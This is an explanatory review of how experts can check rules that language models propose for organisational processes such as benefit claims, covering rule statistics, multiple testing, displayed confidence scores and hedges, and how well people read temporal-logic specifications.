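Suppose an agency accepts 95% of all claims, and a model proposes the rule that claims filed on a Tuesday are accepted. The rule's confidence is 95%, which looks excellent but only matches the base rate, the share of all claims that the agency accepts. Knowing that a claim was filed on a Tuesday therefore doesn't help predict whether the agency will accept it.

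Lift makes this comparison by dividing the confidence of a rule by the base rate of its conclusion, or in symbols P(A and B) ÷ (P(A) × P(B)). A lift of 1 means that the condition and the conclusion are unrelated in the data. A lift above 1 means that the conclusion is more common when the condition holds, and a lift below 1 means that it is less common. The Tuesday rule has a lift of 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1.

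Hämäläinen and Webb work through an imaginary database of 1,000 patients, 30% of whom have heart disease. Some of their rules, with the base rates added:

| Rule | Confidence | Base rate of the conclusion | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking → heart disease | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.33 |
| Coffee → no heart disease | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Sports → no heart disease | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.14 |
| Female and sports → no heart disease | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.15 |
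| Pine bark extract → no heart disease | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.43 |

Sorting this list by confidence would put pine bark at the top and smoking at the bottom. But only one patient in the database takes pine bark extract, and that patient happens to be healthy. Sorting by lift corrects the coffee rule's ranking but leaves pine bark at the top, because lift doesn't account for the number of cases.

The rule about women who do sports has a different fault, an extra condition that only makes it narrower. Its confidence is 0.808 before rounding, against 0.800 for sports alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Models often add conditions, as GPT-4 did 43 times in the COVID-19 monitoring study, so it is worth showing a reviewer how the same rule performs without each one.

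Ignoring the base rate can spoil an entire search on real data. Hämäläinen and Webb report the results of applying the standard method, which keeps rules with high support and high confidence, to Covtype, a well-known benchmark data set. The top 197,183,686 rules were all negative dependencies, meaning that the conclusion is less likely when the condition holds. This is possible when conclusions are very common. If something is true of 99% of all records and of 98% of the records that meet a condition, the rule linking them has a confidence of 98% even though records that meet the condition are less likely to fit the conclusion.

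Lift can make an accurate rule look weak when the outcome it predicts is common. If the agency accepts 95% of claims, even a perfect rule for predicting acceptance has a lift of only 1 ÷ 0.95, or 1.05. A rule that predicts rejection and is right 20% of the time has a lift of 0.20 ÷ 0.05, or 4. Showing confidence and the base rate side by side is probably clearer than dividing them.

### Two hundred candidates

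A significance test calculates the p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a pattern at least as strong as the one in the data. Testing at the 5% level means accepting a rule if its p-value is at most 5%. This is a reasonable precaution for a single rule. But if a model proposes 200 rules whose conditions have nothing to do with their conclusions, about ten will pass, and they will look just like real ones on the reviewer's screen.

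Now suppose that 20 of the 200 rules are real and all 20 pass. About 9 of the 180 empty rules also pass, so 9 of the 29 rules that pass, or 31%, are empty. Statisticians call the expected value of this share the false discovery rate. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) reports a false discovery rate of 41% in a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses and a fixed 5% threshold.

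The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of candidates. With 200 rules, each must reach a p-value of 0.05 ÷ 200 = 0.00025, so the chance of accepting even one empty rule is at most 5%. Many real rules fail such a strict test. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits only the false discovery rate. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.00025, the second with 0.0005, the tenth with 0.0025 and so on. It keeps every rule up to the last one that meets its threshold. Hämäläinen and Webb recommend the stricter control when a single false discovery is intolerable, as with a new medical treatment, and the more lenient control for exploration.

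Both methods need all the candidates at once, but an organisation may get its proposed rules a few at a time. Sargsyan handles this with a method called LORD, in which each test uses up some of the permitted error and each discovery restores some. In Sargsyan's example, the second hypothesis has a p-value of 0.048, which would pass at the 5% level but fails because LORD's threshold at that point is 0.0025. In the simulation, LORD kept the false discovery rate near 1%, well below its 5% target.

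Webb has also proposed testing simple rules less strictly than complicated ones. With 50 possible conditions for a given conclusion, there are 50 rules with one condition and 1,225 with two. Splitting a 5% error allowance evenly between the two groups gives thresholds of 0.0005 for one-condition rules and about 0.00002 for two-condition rules. The threshold is stricter for longer rules because there are many more of them that could pass by luck. The drawback is that a real pattern that needs several conditions may fail the stricter test.

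In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had language models look for patterns in the behaviour of other models. A pattern might be that an image generator asked for cats in kitchens makes at least a certain share of the cats orange. Without correction, the methods they tried had false discovery rates between 0.4 and 0.95.

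They then had each method use half of its queries to find patterns and the other half to test them on new outputs, with a correction for the number of candidates. This brought the false discovery rate down to about the 10% target, but it also removed 36% of the true discoveries on average. A reviewer who receives a filtered list will see far fewer false patterns, but won't be able to tell from the list which true ones are missing.

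Chance is much less of a concern for the eighteen rules at UWV, because the model translated them from an expert's description and each most likely applies to thousands of cases. Chance matters when a model searches data for rules, or when software tests many drafts and passes on only the highest-scoring ones. The reviewer then needs to know how many drafts there were, including the discarded ones.

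### Testing a rule on the data that suggested it

In the five-case log, the two cases that violate the history-check rule are both cancelled applications. An obvious repair is to require a history check unless the applicant cancels. The repaired rule applies to two cases and holds in both, so its confidence rises from 50% to 100%.

The exception makes sense, and an expert might well approve it. But the 100% confidence is no evidence for it, because whoever wrote the exception chose it to remove exactly those two violations. Similarly, if a model reads twenty past claims and proposes a rule that fits all twenty, the fit is no evidence for the rule, because some feature usually happens to separate the accepted claims from the rejected ones.

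Webb's hold-out method deals with this by splitting the data before anyone looks for rules. Any search method can be used, but it runs only on the first part and produces a short list of rules. Those rules are then tested on the second part, with a correction for the number of rules on the list. The correction is mild because it covers perhaps 20 rules instead of the millions the search could have found. But each part holds less data, and a rare pattern may fall entirely into one part and go unnoticed.

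*RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows this principle with rules for sorting texts, such as telling fake reviews from real ones. A language model proposes rules after reading a small sample of training examples, and a statistical model gives each rule a weight. A second set of texts helps decide which rules to keep, and a third, used only for testing, gives the final score. The system also discards any rule that applies to fewer than 20% of the training texts. This is sensible for sorting reviews, but in a benefits agency it would remove every rule about an unusual kind of claim.

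Held-out data also becomes a less reliable test the more often it is used to choose rules. In Kovács and colleagues' system, a model proposes merging or removing rules, and software re-scores the changed set on held-out texts and undoes the change if the score falls. Each decision fits the rules a little more closely to those texts. The reliable score comes from the separate final test, as the quantity pattern showed.

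Keeping data away from a model that can write and run code takes some effort. Sargsyan runs the model's code in an environment without the test file, so no command can open it. Even this fails for public data. The Wine data set in Sargsyan's running example comes with a common software library, so a program can load it without opening the hidden file. A model's training data may also include published analyses of a well-known log, which would make good scores on that log weaker evidence than they appear.

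At UWV, the log is a fairly independent check on the first eighteen rules, because the expert gave them before seeing a flowchart drawn from it. The later rules were responses to such flowcharts, so the log is a less independent check on them. The problem is probably mild, because these rules still expressed the expert's own knowledge and often contradicted the flowchart, but newer claims would test them better.

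### What people do and what they are supposed to do

All these calculations measure how well a rule describes past cases. But many of the rules organisations want are requirements, and a record of what people did cannot establish what they ought to do.

Cecconi and colleagues mention a hospital rule that patients must have an electrocardiogram and a blood test for heart damage before they receive a certain combination of medicines. Suppose the records show both tests in only 60 of 100 cases. The rule describes the hospital's practice poorly but may still be right as a requirement, and the 40 violations are a reason to find out why staff skipped the tests. If a reviewer rejected the rule because of its low confidence, official policy would permit an unsafe practice.

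A rule that describes a bad habit can have very high confidence. If an agency almost never tells rejected claimants how to object, the rule "no letter follows a rejection" might hold in 98% of cases. A model that searches the log for regularities could well propose this rule, and its statistics would look excellent to a reviewer.

Lift is also uninformative here. If every claim in a log contains a payment order, the rule that an order must come before a payment may have a lift of 1, because the order appears whether or not there is a payment. The agency still needs the rule to stop anyone from paying without an order.

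Norouzifar and colleagues suggest that the statistics can reveal "potential compliance issues", which fits the UWV expert's rules, since most of them specify what must or must never happen. However, the constraints have no field for whether a rule is a requirement or a description. If the rule is a requirement, a confidence of 0.8 means that staff broke it in a fifth of the cases it covers, but if it is a description, the same score means that the rule is wrong a fifth of the time. A reviewer should decide whether a rule is a requirement or a description before looking at its score.

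### When the statistics and the expert disagree

When the data contradict a rule that an expert believes, it is most useful to open some of the violating cases. Case 5 in the small log violates the rule that cancellation comes only after creation. Nobody can cancel an application that doesn't exist, so most likely the recording began too late or lost a step. The rule can stay, and someone should repair the data. Cases 3 and 4 violate the history-check rule because the rule left out a legitimate exception.

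Violations can also be real breaches, in which case the reviewer should keep the rule and investigate the staff's practice. The model may also have mixed up two templates, so that the statistics belong to a rule the expert never meant. Sometimes the expert is wrong about how the work is done. Norouzifar and colleagues expect experts to revise their explanations when the statistics contradict them, which is reasonable when those explanations describe the work. A reviewer can't tell which of these explains the violations from a percentage alone, but often can after reading ten or twenty case files.

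Disagreement is harder to resolve when the data support a rule that the expert doubts. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) describes an example from breast cancer diagnosis. Data mining produced a statistically significant rule that linked the density and volume of calcifications (small calcium deposits in the breast) to malignancy. The radiologist had no such rule and considered it risky without more evidence. The radiologist's closest rule also required the calcifications to have an irregular shape, which the data alone could not confirm.

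In that situation, the reviewer should say what is missing from the data, as the radiologist did, and have someone collect it for a sample of cases. If the rule works only because density and volume tend to go with irregular shape, it will fail for patients in whom they don't. An expert who can't name anything missing has a weaker case, and new data should then count for more. Until the missing data have been collected and checked, the safest course is to leave the rule unapproved, although if the existing practice is harmful, waiting prolongs the harm.

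### The minimum a reviewer should see

Two decimals next to a checkbox are not enough to answer the questions above. For the history-check rule, a short table would do much better:

| Information | History check after creation |
|---|---|
| Raw counts | 5 cases; 4 activate the rule, 2 satisfy it and 2 violate it |
| Interval | True confidence between about 7% and 93% |
| Base rate | 2 of all 5 cases contain a history check |
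| Violating cases | Cases 3 and 4, both cancelled straight after creation |
| Origin of the data | An illustrative log, which the people who chose the rule had in front of them |

For a real log, the last row should give the period, the office and the computer system the cases come from. It should also show whether the model or the expert saw those cases before proposing the rule, and how many other candidate rules were tested on them. If thousands of cases violate a rule, the reviewer should get a random sample, because the first twenty on file may all come from the same week.

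## How do displayed statistics and confidence scores change reviewers' judgments?

Counts, intervals and base rates help only if the reviewer reads them correctly. One obstacle is the word "confidence", which can stand for three different quantities. Suppose a screen shows "confidence: 90%" next to the rule that a payment needs an earlier payment order. The number could be any of these:

- Rule confidence: 90% of past cases with a payment had an earlier order.
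- Stated confidence: the model puts the chance that its rule is right at 90%.
- The reviewer's own certainty: the expert who approved the rule was 90% sure of it.

The three kinds of confidence can differ widely for the same rule. If staff often paid without an order, the rule confidence would be low. The model's stated confidence could still justifiably be 99% if it had translated the expert's sentence correctly, and the expert might be certain because the law requires the order.

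Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 about confidence labels. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between these readings during a single interview. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. In a rule review, that would be the most harmful misreading, because the reviewer would skip the check that the score is supposed to guide.

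### Long rules and small samples

People's judgment of a rule may depend partly on its length. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) asked crowd workers to compare pairs of rules and choose the more plausible one. Each pair had a shorter rule and a longer one that covered a similar number of cases. Algorithms had mined the rules from data on mushrooms, films, cities and traffic accidents. In one pair, the short rule was that a mushroom with a certain smell is edible. The long one required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores.

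In 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs of rules, people preferred the longer rule when the rules were about mushrooms or cities, but length made no clear difference for films or traffic accidents. The rank correlation between length and preference, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise together, was 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for cities. Participants saw no statistics, and the researchers had mostly matched the rules in each pair on support and confidence, so the data gave no reason to prefer the longer one.

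Fürnkranz and colleagues connect this preference with the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and asked people whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and a feminist. 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Rules differ somewhat, because adding a condition to an if-then rule narrows the cases it covers and can make it more accurate. But if a fuller description feels more fitting, reviewers will too readily accept the needless conditions that models often add.

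Some of the preference for longer rules seems to come from misreading "and". "Friends and colleagues" usually means both groups together, but "and" in a rule means that every condition must hold at once. When the researchers added questions about this to the entry quiz, the share of workers who failed it rose from 11% to 31% for the city rules and from 13% to 44% for the mushroom rules. Among those who passed, the preference disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, with a correlation of 0.28.

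Experts may also prefer longer rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected mined rules as too short and preferred explanations that gave a weight to every attribute. A doctor can have good reasons for wanting more than one finding before making a diagnosis, so this preference isn't necessarily a bias.

Displayed statistics can also lead reviewers to misjudge a rule. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) discusses twenty biases that could distort how people read mined rules. One is insensitivity to sample size, which leads people to give too much weight to how strong the evidence looks and too little to how much of it there is. In the paper's example, one rule about well-rated films has 80% confidence and 10% support, and another has 90% confidence and 1% support. The bias would lead people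 to choose the second rule, although it rests on far fewer films. Even psychologists with statistical training have shown this bias.

Kliegr and colleagues recommend showing counts such as "80 out of 100" instead of percentages, because people make fewer errors with counts. Their review applies findings from general psychology to rules, and they say that experiments with rules are still needed.

Fürnkranz and colleagues ran an experiment with 32 pairs of film rules. One group saw only the rules, while another also saw statistics for them. In one pair, 995 films met the first rule's condition and 518 of them had the predicted bad rating, which gave the rule a confidence of 52%. The competing rule covered 55 films and was correct for 29, a confidence of 53%. The 95% interval for the true confidence is roughly 49% to 55% for the first rule and 40% to 65% for the second.

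People's preferences were unrelated to a rule's support or confidence when the statistics weren't shown. When they were shown, preference had a correlation of 0.24 with confidence and −0.08 with support, and the −0.08 is indistinguishable from zero. So people used the confidence percentage and apparently ignored the amount of evidence, even though the recommended counts were displayed. An interval might be harder to overlook, but the experiment didn't include one.

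Ignoring support may also have done little harm here. One of the two mining algorithms kept only rules with at least about 20 correctly predicted films, so none of its rules rested on just 3 correct cases out of 3. The 160 judgments in each group came from crowd workers who earned seven cents apiece and were told that they didn't need to check whether the rules were correct. The experiment shows what makes a rule attractive, but not whether statistics help anyone catch a wrong one.

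### Calibrated scores and the errors they leave

Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Of all the rules with a score of 90%, 90% should be right, and of those with 60%, 60%. The scores on this imaginary list of 100 proposed rules are perfectly calibrated:

| Stated confidence | Rules | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 |

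If the model had given the first group 99%, those scores would be 9 points too high. A common measure, the expected calibration error, averages such gaps, weighting each by its group's share of the rules. It would be 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2 points here, but it is zero for the scores in the table.

Suppose a reviewer approves the 80 high-scoring rules unread and reviews the other 20 without error. The reviewer catches 8 of the 16 wrong rules (50%), and 8 of the 92 approved rules (8.7%) are wrong. The score can't help the reviewer find those eight, because the 72 correct rules in the high-scoring group have the same score. Finding them requires knowledge that the score doesn't reflect.

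A calibrated score can be useless to a reviewer. If the model gave all 100 rules a score of 84% and exactly 84 were right, the scores would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the reviewer find the 16 wrong rules. The reviewer also needs discrimination, which means higher scores for right rules than for wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right rule has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 is perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scores in the table have an AUC of 0.68.

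*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results for language models answering factual questions and finds that most AUCs lie between 0.70 and 0.85. At that level, withholding doubtful answers also removes many valid ones. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to discard more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate to 5%. An agency that discarded low-scoring drafts could likewise lose many good rules. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines how public services check their AI systems, also distinguishes between producing a confidence score and being able to use it to predict failures.

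### A model's score on the screen

A displayed score can change how much people trust a system, how often they agree with it and how often they are right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and that the two don't always go together. People may follow a system to save time even if they hardly trust it. Many experiments measure reliance by agreement, the share of final answers that match the machine's, which doesn't show whether those answers are correct.

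An early experiment shows that people's agreement with a model can change without a matching change in their accuracy. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 online workers guessed from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then chose between their own answer and the model's. Half of them also saw a well-calibrated confidence score, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10".

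Participants who saw confidence scores switched to the model's answer more often, mainly when the score was above 80%. People are supposed to use scores this way, but the participants' final answers were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and the model struggled with the same cases. The two mostly agreed already when the score was high, and when it was low, people's own guesses were even less accurate than the model's, so ignoring the model didn't help. With only nine people in each of eight groups, the experiment could easily have missed a small improvement.

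The scores in that experiment were honest. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, studied what happens when they aren't. They had 126 people identify cities in photographs with the help of an AI system that was right 70% of the time in every group. Only the scores differed:

| Average score shown | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
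|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Shifting the scores by ten points in either direction removed about 40% of the benefit. People's ratings of how much they trusted the system did not differ significantly between the groups, so an organisation that surveyed its reviewers about trust would not have detected the shift. Only 26% of participants with inflated scores recognised that the scores were too high, and 29% of those with deflated scores recognised that they were too low.

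In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told 126 other people whether the scores were too high or too low, and after each practice task told them whether the answer was correct. About three quarters now recognised the problem. Their trust fell, and they followed less of the overconfident system's wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its correct advice. Overall, they did no better than people who had received no warning. Apparently, it is hard to use a warning that scores run high without knowing which scores are wrong.

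### Doubt in words

Language models can also express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants saw answers from an AI search engine designed to get four of the questions wrong. In two groups, half of the answers began with a first-person or impersonal hedge.

| What participants saw | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy |
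|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but..." on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| "It's not clear, but..." on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedge significantly changed agreement and accuracy compared with unhedged answers, although its effects did not differ significantly from the impersonal hedge's. It also lowered people's confidence in the answers and their wish to use the system, but not how trustworthy they thought the system was.

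The hedges were assigned at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. They probably helped by reminding people to check. With first-person hedges, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. The extra checking is valuable when a machine is wrong half the time. If nine out of ten proposed rules are right, most of the extra checks will find nothing, and reviewers may well start to ignore the hedges. Even in this experiment, the hedges only brought people back to about the accuracy of those who had no AI answers.

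Hedges are more useful when they appear on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. They calculated internal confidence from the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. Readers saw the model's answer and explanation, but not these probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. For GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78, but readers' estimates reached only about 0.59 or 0.60. Longer explanations raised readers' estimates without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

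In another round, the explanations began with phrases ranging from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", chosen independently of the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then analysed only the cases in which the phrase matched that confidence. The readers' estimates in these cases were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate. Most readers lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. Across all the multiple-choice questions, they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, their new answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's had been right 39% of the time.

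A rule reviewer can leave a doubtful rule unapproved, or ask someone else, without knowing the right rule. This is an advantage over the participants, who had to give an answer, so recognising a doubtful one was of little use unless they knew a better one.

Since a rule has several clauses, the doubtful ones could be marked individually. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested similar ways of showing uncertainty with 192 people and eight medical questions. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own score. A third saw doubtful words shaded in red, and a fourth saw no scores.

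Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The diagram left agreement unchanged, but both it and the single score made people less sure of their own answers. With the diagram, people also checked less, clicking on the sources for 32% of the questions instead of 56% and searching the web for 25% instead of 34%. None of the displays significantly changed people's confidence in the AI or the accuracy of their answers. Villavicencio and colleagues think the diagram may have let people judge reliability without looking elsewhere. That would be a poor substitute for checking the source in rule review, where a wrong number or a dropped condition often shows up only when the reviewer compares the rule with the source.

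### How sure the reviewer feels

Reviewers' confidence in their own decisions is probably not independent of the model's confidence score. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7. The average was about 5.9 when the AI system's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Average confidence differed only about half as much between correct and incorrect advice. If a model gives a wrong rule a high score, the reviewer may therefore feel surer as well, and an organisation that treats the reviewer's confidence as a second opinion could mistake it for independent support.

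Certainty can also change while accuracy stays the same. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37% of the questions correctly on their own and 50% after seeing an AI system's answer. After they read its explanation, they were more confident, but their accuracy was 49%. Villavicencio and colleagues instead observed a loss of certainty without any change in accuracy.

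### From single answers to proposed rules

None of these experiments randomly varied whether experts saw support and rule confidence while reviewing rules written by a language model. The film experiment comes closest, but its participants were crowd workers, its rules came from mining algorithms, and nobody measured how many wrong rules people caught. We can therefore only infer from other situations how much these two statistics help or mislead someone like the expert at UWV.

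Expert reviewers probably neglect sample size too, since even people with statistical training are prone to doing so. An expert who knows the field may recognise that a rule covers something rare and so give its percentage less weight. It is less clear that scores would also fail to improve experts' accuracy. The participants in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Steyvers and colleagues knew little that the machine didn't, whereas the specialist who rejected the PostgreSQL rule knew why it made no sense. A low score could direct such a reviewer's attention to a rule they are able to judge.

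In the experiments on AI answers, a calibrated high score was evidence that the answer was right, but a rule's confidence only describes what staff did. Reviewers who prefer high percentages, as the crowd workers did, will therefore tend to approve rules that reflect bad habits and reject requirements that staff often ignore.

Warren and colleagues tested confidence labels, percentages and source indicators on 5,151 people. The displays had small effects on how people perceived an answer, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Reviewers of rules get less feedback than these participants did. Someone who approves a benefit rule may not learn that it was wrong for months, if ever, and until then no feedback counters the effect of the displayed number.

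## Can people tell whether a formal rule is right by reading it?

If the numbers on the screen help so little, reviewers have to rely on reading the rule. Researchers often recommend rules over neural networks because a rule is short and every term in it has a meaning, so a person should be able to check it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked for evidence of this in papers about temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about when things happen. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret such rules. Three cited research on people to support the claim, and none involved asking anyone but the paper's own authors to read the rules.

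### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then tested the claim with a simple game. On a grid, a blue team must reach a flag and bring it back to its home area while avoiding red agents, which never move. Participants saw a starting position and a specification, meaning a set of rules that limits which routes blue may take. They chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every route that obeys it wins.
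- It is invalid, because no route can obey it.
- It is invalid, because some route obeys it and still loses.

Most of the 62 participants were volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also invited specialists in formal methods, the mathematical study of such specifications. After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 specifications drawn at random from a set of 60. Some appeared as formulas in signal temporal logic (the STL of the title), some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants earned 67 cents for each correct answer.

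On average, they judged 13.6 of the 30 correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This is somewhat better than the roughly 33% expected from guessing evenly among the three answers. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have averaged 50%.

The average combines very different results for valid and invalid specifications. Participants judged valid ones correctly more often than not (by 0.82 standard deviations), but they were usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose (by 1.12 standard deviations), and both differences were large. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for one winning route and stopped once they found it.

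Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher (rank correlation 0.28), but scores varied widely even among the 13 who knew the subject well. These 13 were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Across all participants, confidence was only 0.09 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which is too small a difference to act on.

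Participants preferred the English text, but the researchers detected no effect of format on accuracy, which suggests that the symbols weren't the main obstacle. They also detected no effect of complexity, although accuracy fell slightly as the specifications grew, and all of them were fairly small, with 17 to 49 symbols.

The task was an abstract game that was new to everyone, and most participants were not specialists of any kind. The expert at UWV, who knows what happens to real claims, might well do better. But nobody told the participants that a machine had written the specifications or recommended approving them, so automation bias can't explain their leaning towards "valid". In a review of model-written rules, automation bias could add to that leaning.

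### Searching for the route that loses

An invented specification for this game shows how the mistake can happen. Suppose the blue agent starts in its home area and must obey three rules:

1. At some point in the first 20 steps, the agent is at the flag.
2. At some point in the first 30 steps, the agent is in its home area.
3. The agent never touches a red agent.

This sounds like a sensible plan to fetch the flag, come home and stay safe. A reader can easily picture a route that does all this, but that shows only that the specification allows at least one winning route. The specification is valid only if it allows no losing routes.

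A reviewer can test the specification by listing the ways to lose and asking which rule prevents each. Rule 3 prevents the agent from touching a red agent, and rule 1 prevents it from never reaching the flag. Rule 2 seems to prevent it from staying at the flag, but the agent already satisfied that rule by starting at home. It can therefore walk to the flag, stay there and lose without breaking any rule. This counterexample is enough to reject the specification, and no number of winning routes would have justified approving it.

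People trained in temporal logic make similar mistakes. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to write a formula for a red light that is on at exactly one moment. Several wrote, in effect, that the light is on at some point and stays off after that, which allows it to have been on earlier too. Four of the answers from researchers contained this mistake.

For benefits, the rule would be that at some point the agency makes a payment and none after it. A claim with one payment satisfies this, but so does a claim with three, because no payment follows the third. Every completed claim with at least one payment satisfies the rule, so it doesn't prevent the double payments it was meant to prevent. Running it on past claims wouldn't reveal the mistake unless someone looked at the claims that satisfy it, because claims with two or three payments wouldn't count as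 violations.

### Making people show their work

If people go wrong because they stop at the first winning route, making them explore more routes might help. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested this with 55 people and a similar game. Each participant judged ten specifications, this time with only two possible answers, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

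One group only read the specifications. The other two had to draw routes that obeyed the specification before answering. They needed three winning routes to answer "valid" and one losing route to answer "invalid". For one of these two groups, software also rejected any route that broke the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
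| Drawing routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing routes took about twice as long, and the differences in accuracy were not significant. With only about 15 people per group in the analysis, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The overall accuracy of 65% isn't clearly better than the earlier 45%, because people had one fewer wrong answer to choose from.

The exercise may have failed because it asked for three winning routes, and an invalid specification may allow many of those. When the specification was invalid, participants who answered wrongly were more likely than the others to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They had understood the rules well enough to follow them, but they had not found a route that obeyed the rules and still lost. Hurley and colleagues likewise suggest that drawing routes may narrow people's attention to a small part of what a specification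 allows.

One participant described a better method: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." If the robot couldn't get tagged, the participant checked whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest that people who look for loopholes at work, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, might be better at this kind of checking than specialists in logic. Neither experiment tested this, but if it is true, benefit agencies already employ people suited to the task.

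The follow-up did not find the bias towards answering "valid". Whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on how often people judged it correctly. In the two drawing groups, the extra work of answering "valid" may have offset any bias, since people had to draw three routes for that answer and only one for "invalid". That can't explain the result in the reading group. The follow-up also had fewer judgments, which would have made a bias harder to detect.

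### What readers take "until" and "if" to mean

A reviewer can also go wrong before looking for any counterexample, by misunderstanding what a rule says. Greenman and colleagues began their study after a research talk in which the speaker's short introduction to temporal logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the fairly knowledgeable audience noticed. They gave people formulas to put into English and English sentences to turn into formulas:

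| Participants | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, a year later | 24% | 47% |

Reading formulas was easier than writing them, which is encouraging for workflows where a model writes and a person reads. But the formulas were very short, and participants only had to say what each one meant, not whether it was the right rule.

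Many errors concerned the word "until". In the temporal logic the study used, "x until y" requires y to happen eventually, while in ordinary English y may never happen. Half of the students in the larger group missed this. Suppose a rule keeps a claim blocked until the claimant sends the correct bank details. In the formal reading, the claimant must eventually send them. The UWV expert had said that such a claim may end while still blocked, so an expert who read "until" in the everyday way could approve a rule that contradicts their own account.

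Another formula meant that whenever the red light is on, it is off at the next moment and on again at the one after. Some people translated this as a light that blinks forever, but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula. Greenman and colleagues suspect a kind of confirmation bias. They think people might have avoided the error if they had also had to give one example that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't.

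People can make mistakes even with the word "if." In *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot tested people who knew Z, a formal language for describing software. Most had also studied logic. In one experiment, 40 of them drew conclusions from if-then rules without time pressure. The table applies the four kinds of inference to an invented rule, "If a claimant's documents are complete, the agency pays."

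| What the reader knows | Tempting conclusion | Does it follow? | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The documents are complete | The agency pays | Yes | 98% |
| The agency doesn't pay | The documents are incomplete | Yes | 83% |
| The documents are incomplete | The agency doesn't pay | No | 85% |
| The agency pays | The documents are complete | No | 73% |

The paper's ranking reverses the last two percentages, but the last inference is the hardest according to both its text and its statistical model, so the labels were most likely swapped. In the worst version of that inference, up to 45% of participants drew the false conclusion.

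Both false conclusions matter in a review because they make a rule seem to cover more than it does. The invented rule doesn't forbid paying claims with incomplete documents, so a reviewer who thinks it does won't notice that a rule forbidding this is missing.

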